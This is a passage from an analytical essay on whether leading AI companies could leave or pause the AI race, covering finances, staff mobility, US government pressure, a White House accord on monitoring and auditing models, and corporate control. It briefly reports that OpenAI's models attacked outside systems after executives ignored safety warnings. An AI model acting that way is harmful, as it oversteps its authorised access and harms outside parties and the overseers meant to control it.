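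Contracts for computing power are a heavier burden. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments at roughly $800 billion, about six times the $131 billion it had on hand. That is about twelve years of revenue at the rate of the third quarter of 2026, when the company took in $16.8 billion. Suppliers cannot require Anthropic to use their computers for training, so it could use them to serve customers or do safety research. But if customers moved to rivals' newer models, Anthropic might be unable to pay. In a bankruptcy, its creditors could press for the sale of everything valuable, including the models its leaders had been afraid to keep developing.

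Alphabet and Meta could leave the race and still have enormous advertising businesses. OpenAI and Anthropic sell little besides AI, so a long exit could destroy them. Such a company might survive a pause of several months on its savings. Anthropic looks better placed than most start-ups to do this because of its large reserve and positive cash flow in the first half of 2026.

### Staff who can carry the work elsewhere

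California, where most of the leading American labs are based, does not enforce agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor. A company that left the race could keep its models and sue anyone who took its trade secrets, but it could not prevent its researchers from using their skills to speed up a rival.

The same freedom gives worried employees power over a company that refuses to stop. The 2023 revolt succeeded because nearly everybody signed and had a credible place to go. The 1,200 people who signed the July 2026 letter on pacing work for several companies and did not threaten to resign. A few dozen people who knew how to run the largest training jobs might have more leverage than all the other signatories, since a lab would struggle to replace them quickly. They would need to act together and give up very valuable shares.

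Anthropic's employees will also have a special class of shares that lets them vote on limited matters. Mowshowitz thinks they could help the founders defeat a trust that tried to force a stop. Whether they would do so depends on what they believed by then, which may be quite different from what OpenAI's staff believed in 2023.

### Would the government allow it?

On 8 September 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, applied the lock-in view to a whole country. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," he said, as quoted by Axios, adding that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead in AI. The remark may have been partly a bargaining position, since *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting* (Gonzalez, 2026) places it among tougher statements before talks with Beijing. In May Bessent had told CNBC that China was willing to discuss AI guardrails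 because the United States was ahead (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*).

Bessent predicted what would happen to the country if it paused, but he did not order any company to do anything. If one lab left the race, several other American labs would remain in it. OpenAI halted training of its most advanced models less than two weeks after he spoke.

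The government also has economic reasons to dislike a broad halt. About 40% of the US stock market depends on expectations about AI, and a record third of American wealth is in shares, according to Axios' article on the labs' prisoner's dilemma. If a leading AI company announced that its next model would probably kill everyone, the announcement could start a financial crisis even if nobody ever trained the model.

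Three weeks after Bessent's remark, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. Companies are to monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check that the controls work, hire an outside auditor, and make an independent board committee responsible for getting problems fixed. In December, Reuters reported that the White House had given the companies until the end of the year to form the internal teams and hire auditors.

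The accord, which Trump called morally binding, creates no legal requirements and gives nobody a new power to halt training. It could help an exit mainly by getting bad news to directors. Basu recounts that on the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside safety warnings months before the company's models attacked outside systems. An auditor who reports to a board committee is harder for executives to ignore. At Meta, though, the committee's members would still owe their seats to Zuckerberg.

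No existing American law clearly allows the government to make a company train a more capable model. The Defense Production Act of 1950, whose main powers Congress has to renew periodically, comes closest. It lets the president require companies to accept orders for national defence and fill them first. In February 2026 Amodei wrote that the Pentagon had threatened to use the act to remove Anthropic's restrictions on military uses of Claude. That threat concerned an existing model. Under the act's regulations, a supplier can refuse an order for something it doesn't supply, which might well include a model it has decided not to build.

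Seizing the company would be harder still. In 1952 President Truman took over the country's steel mills to keep them running despite a planned strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled that he needed authority from Congress. Congress could grant such authority over AI companies, but the constitutional ban on involuntary servitude would still protect researchers who refused to work.

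The government can punish a company without compelling it. The Miami Herald reported in April that the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a threat to the US supply chain, under a power it normally reserves for foreign adversaries. A federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one in September, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. The dispute was about military uses of Claude, and nobody has tested whether an administration would treat a refusal to build new models the same way. Losing government contracts might deter a company that thought disaster merely possible, but probably not one that expected extinction.

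### Few people or many

| Company | Whose agreement would make a stop last | Who could undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Zuckerberg | Nobody inside the company |
| Alphabet | Page and Brin together, or most of the board if they don't object | Page and Brin together |
| Anthropic | Amodei, most of the founders and the directors whom the trust elects | The board, by replacing Amodei; possibly founders and employees, if the trust had imposed the stop |
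| OpenAI | Altman and most of the two overlapping boards, with enough staff support to keep the work from moving | The Foundation, by replacing directors; in practice, staff and a partner with enough computers |

One person could take Meta out of the race, and two could take Alphabet out. Anthropic would need a larger group to agree, perhaps one or two dozen people, many of whom have worked together for years and already take the danger seriously. OpenAI would need the widest agreement, because its employees have reason to think, from the company's history, that they can reverse a board's decision.

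Concentrated control also makes it easier for a leader to refuse an exit. If every researcher and every other director at Meta expected a catastrophe and Zuckerberg did not, they could resign or slow the work down, but they could not commit the company to stopping. The leaders who have spoken most openly about the chance of disaster mostly run companies where they would need others' support to stop. Zuckerberg, Page and Brin, whose beliefs would matter most, have given no widely quoted estimate of that chance.
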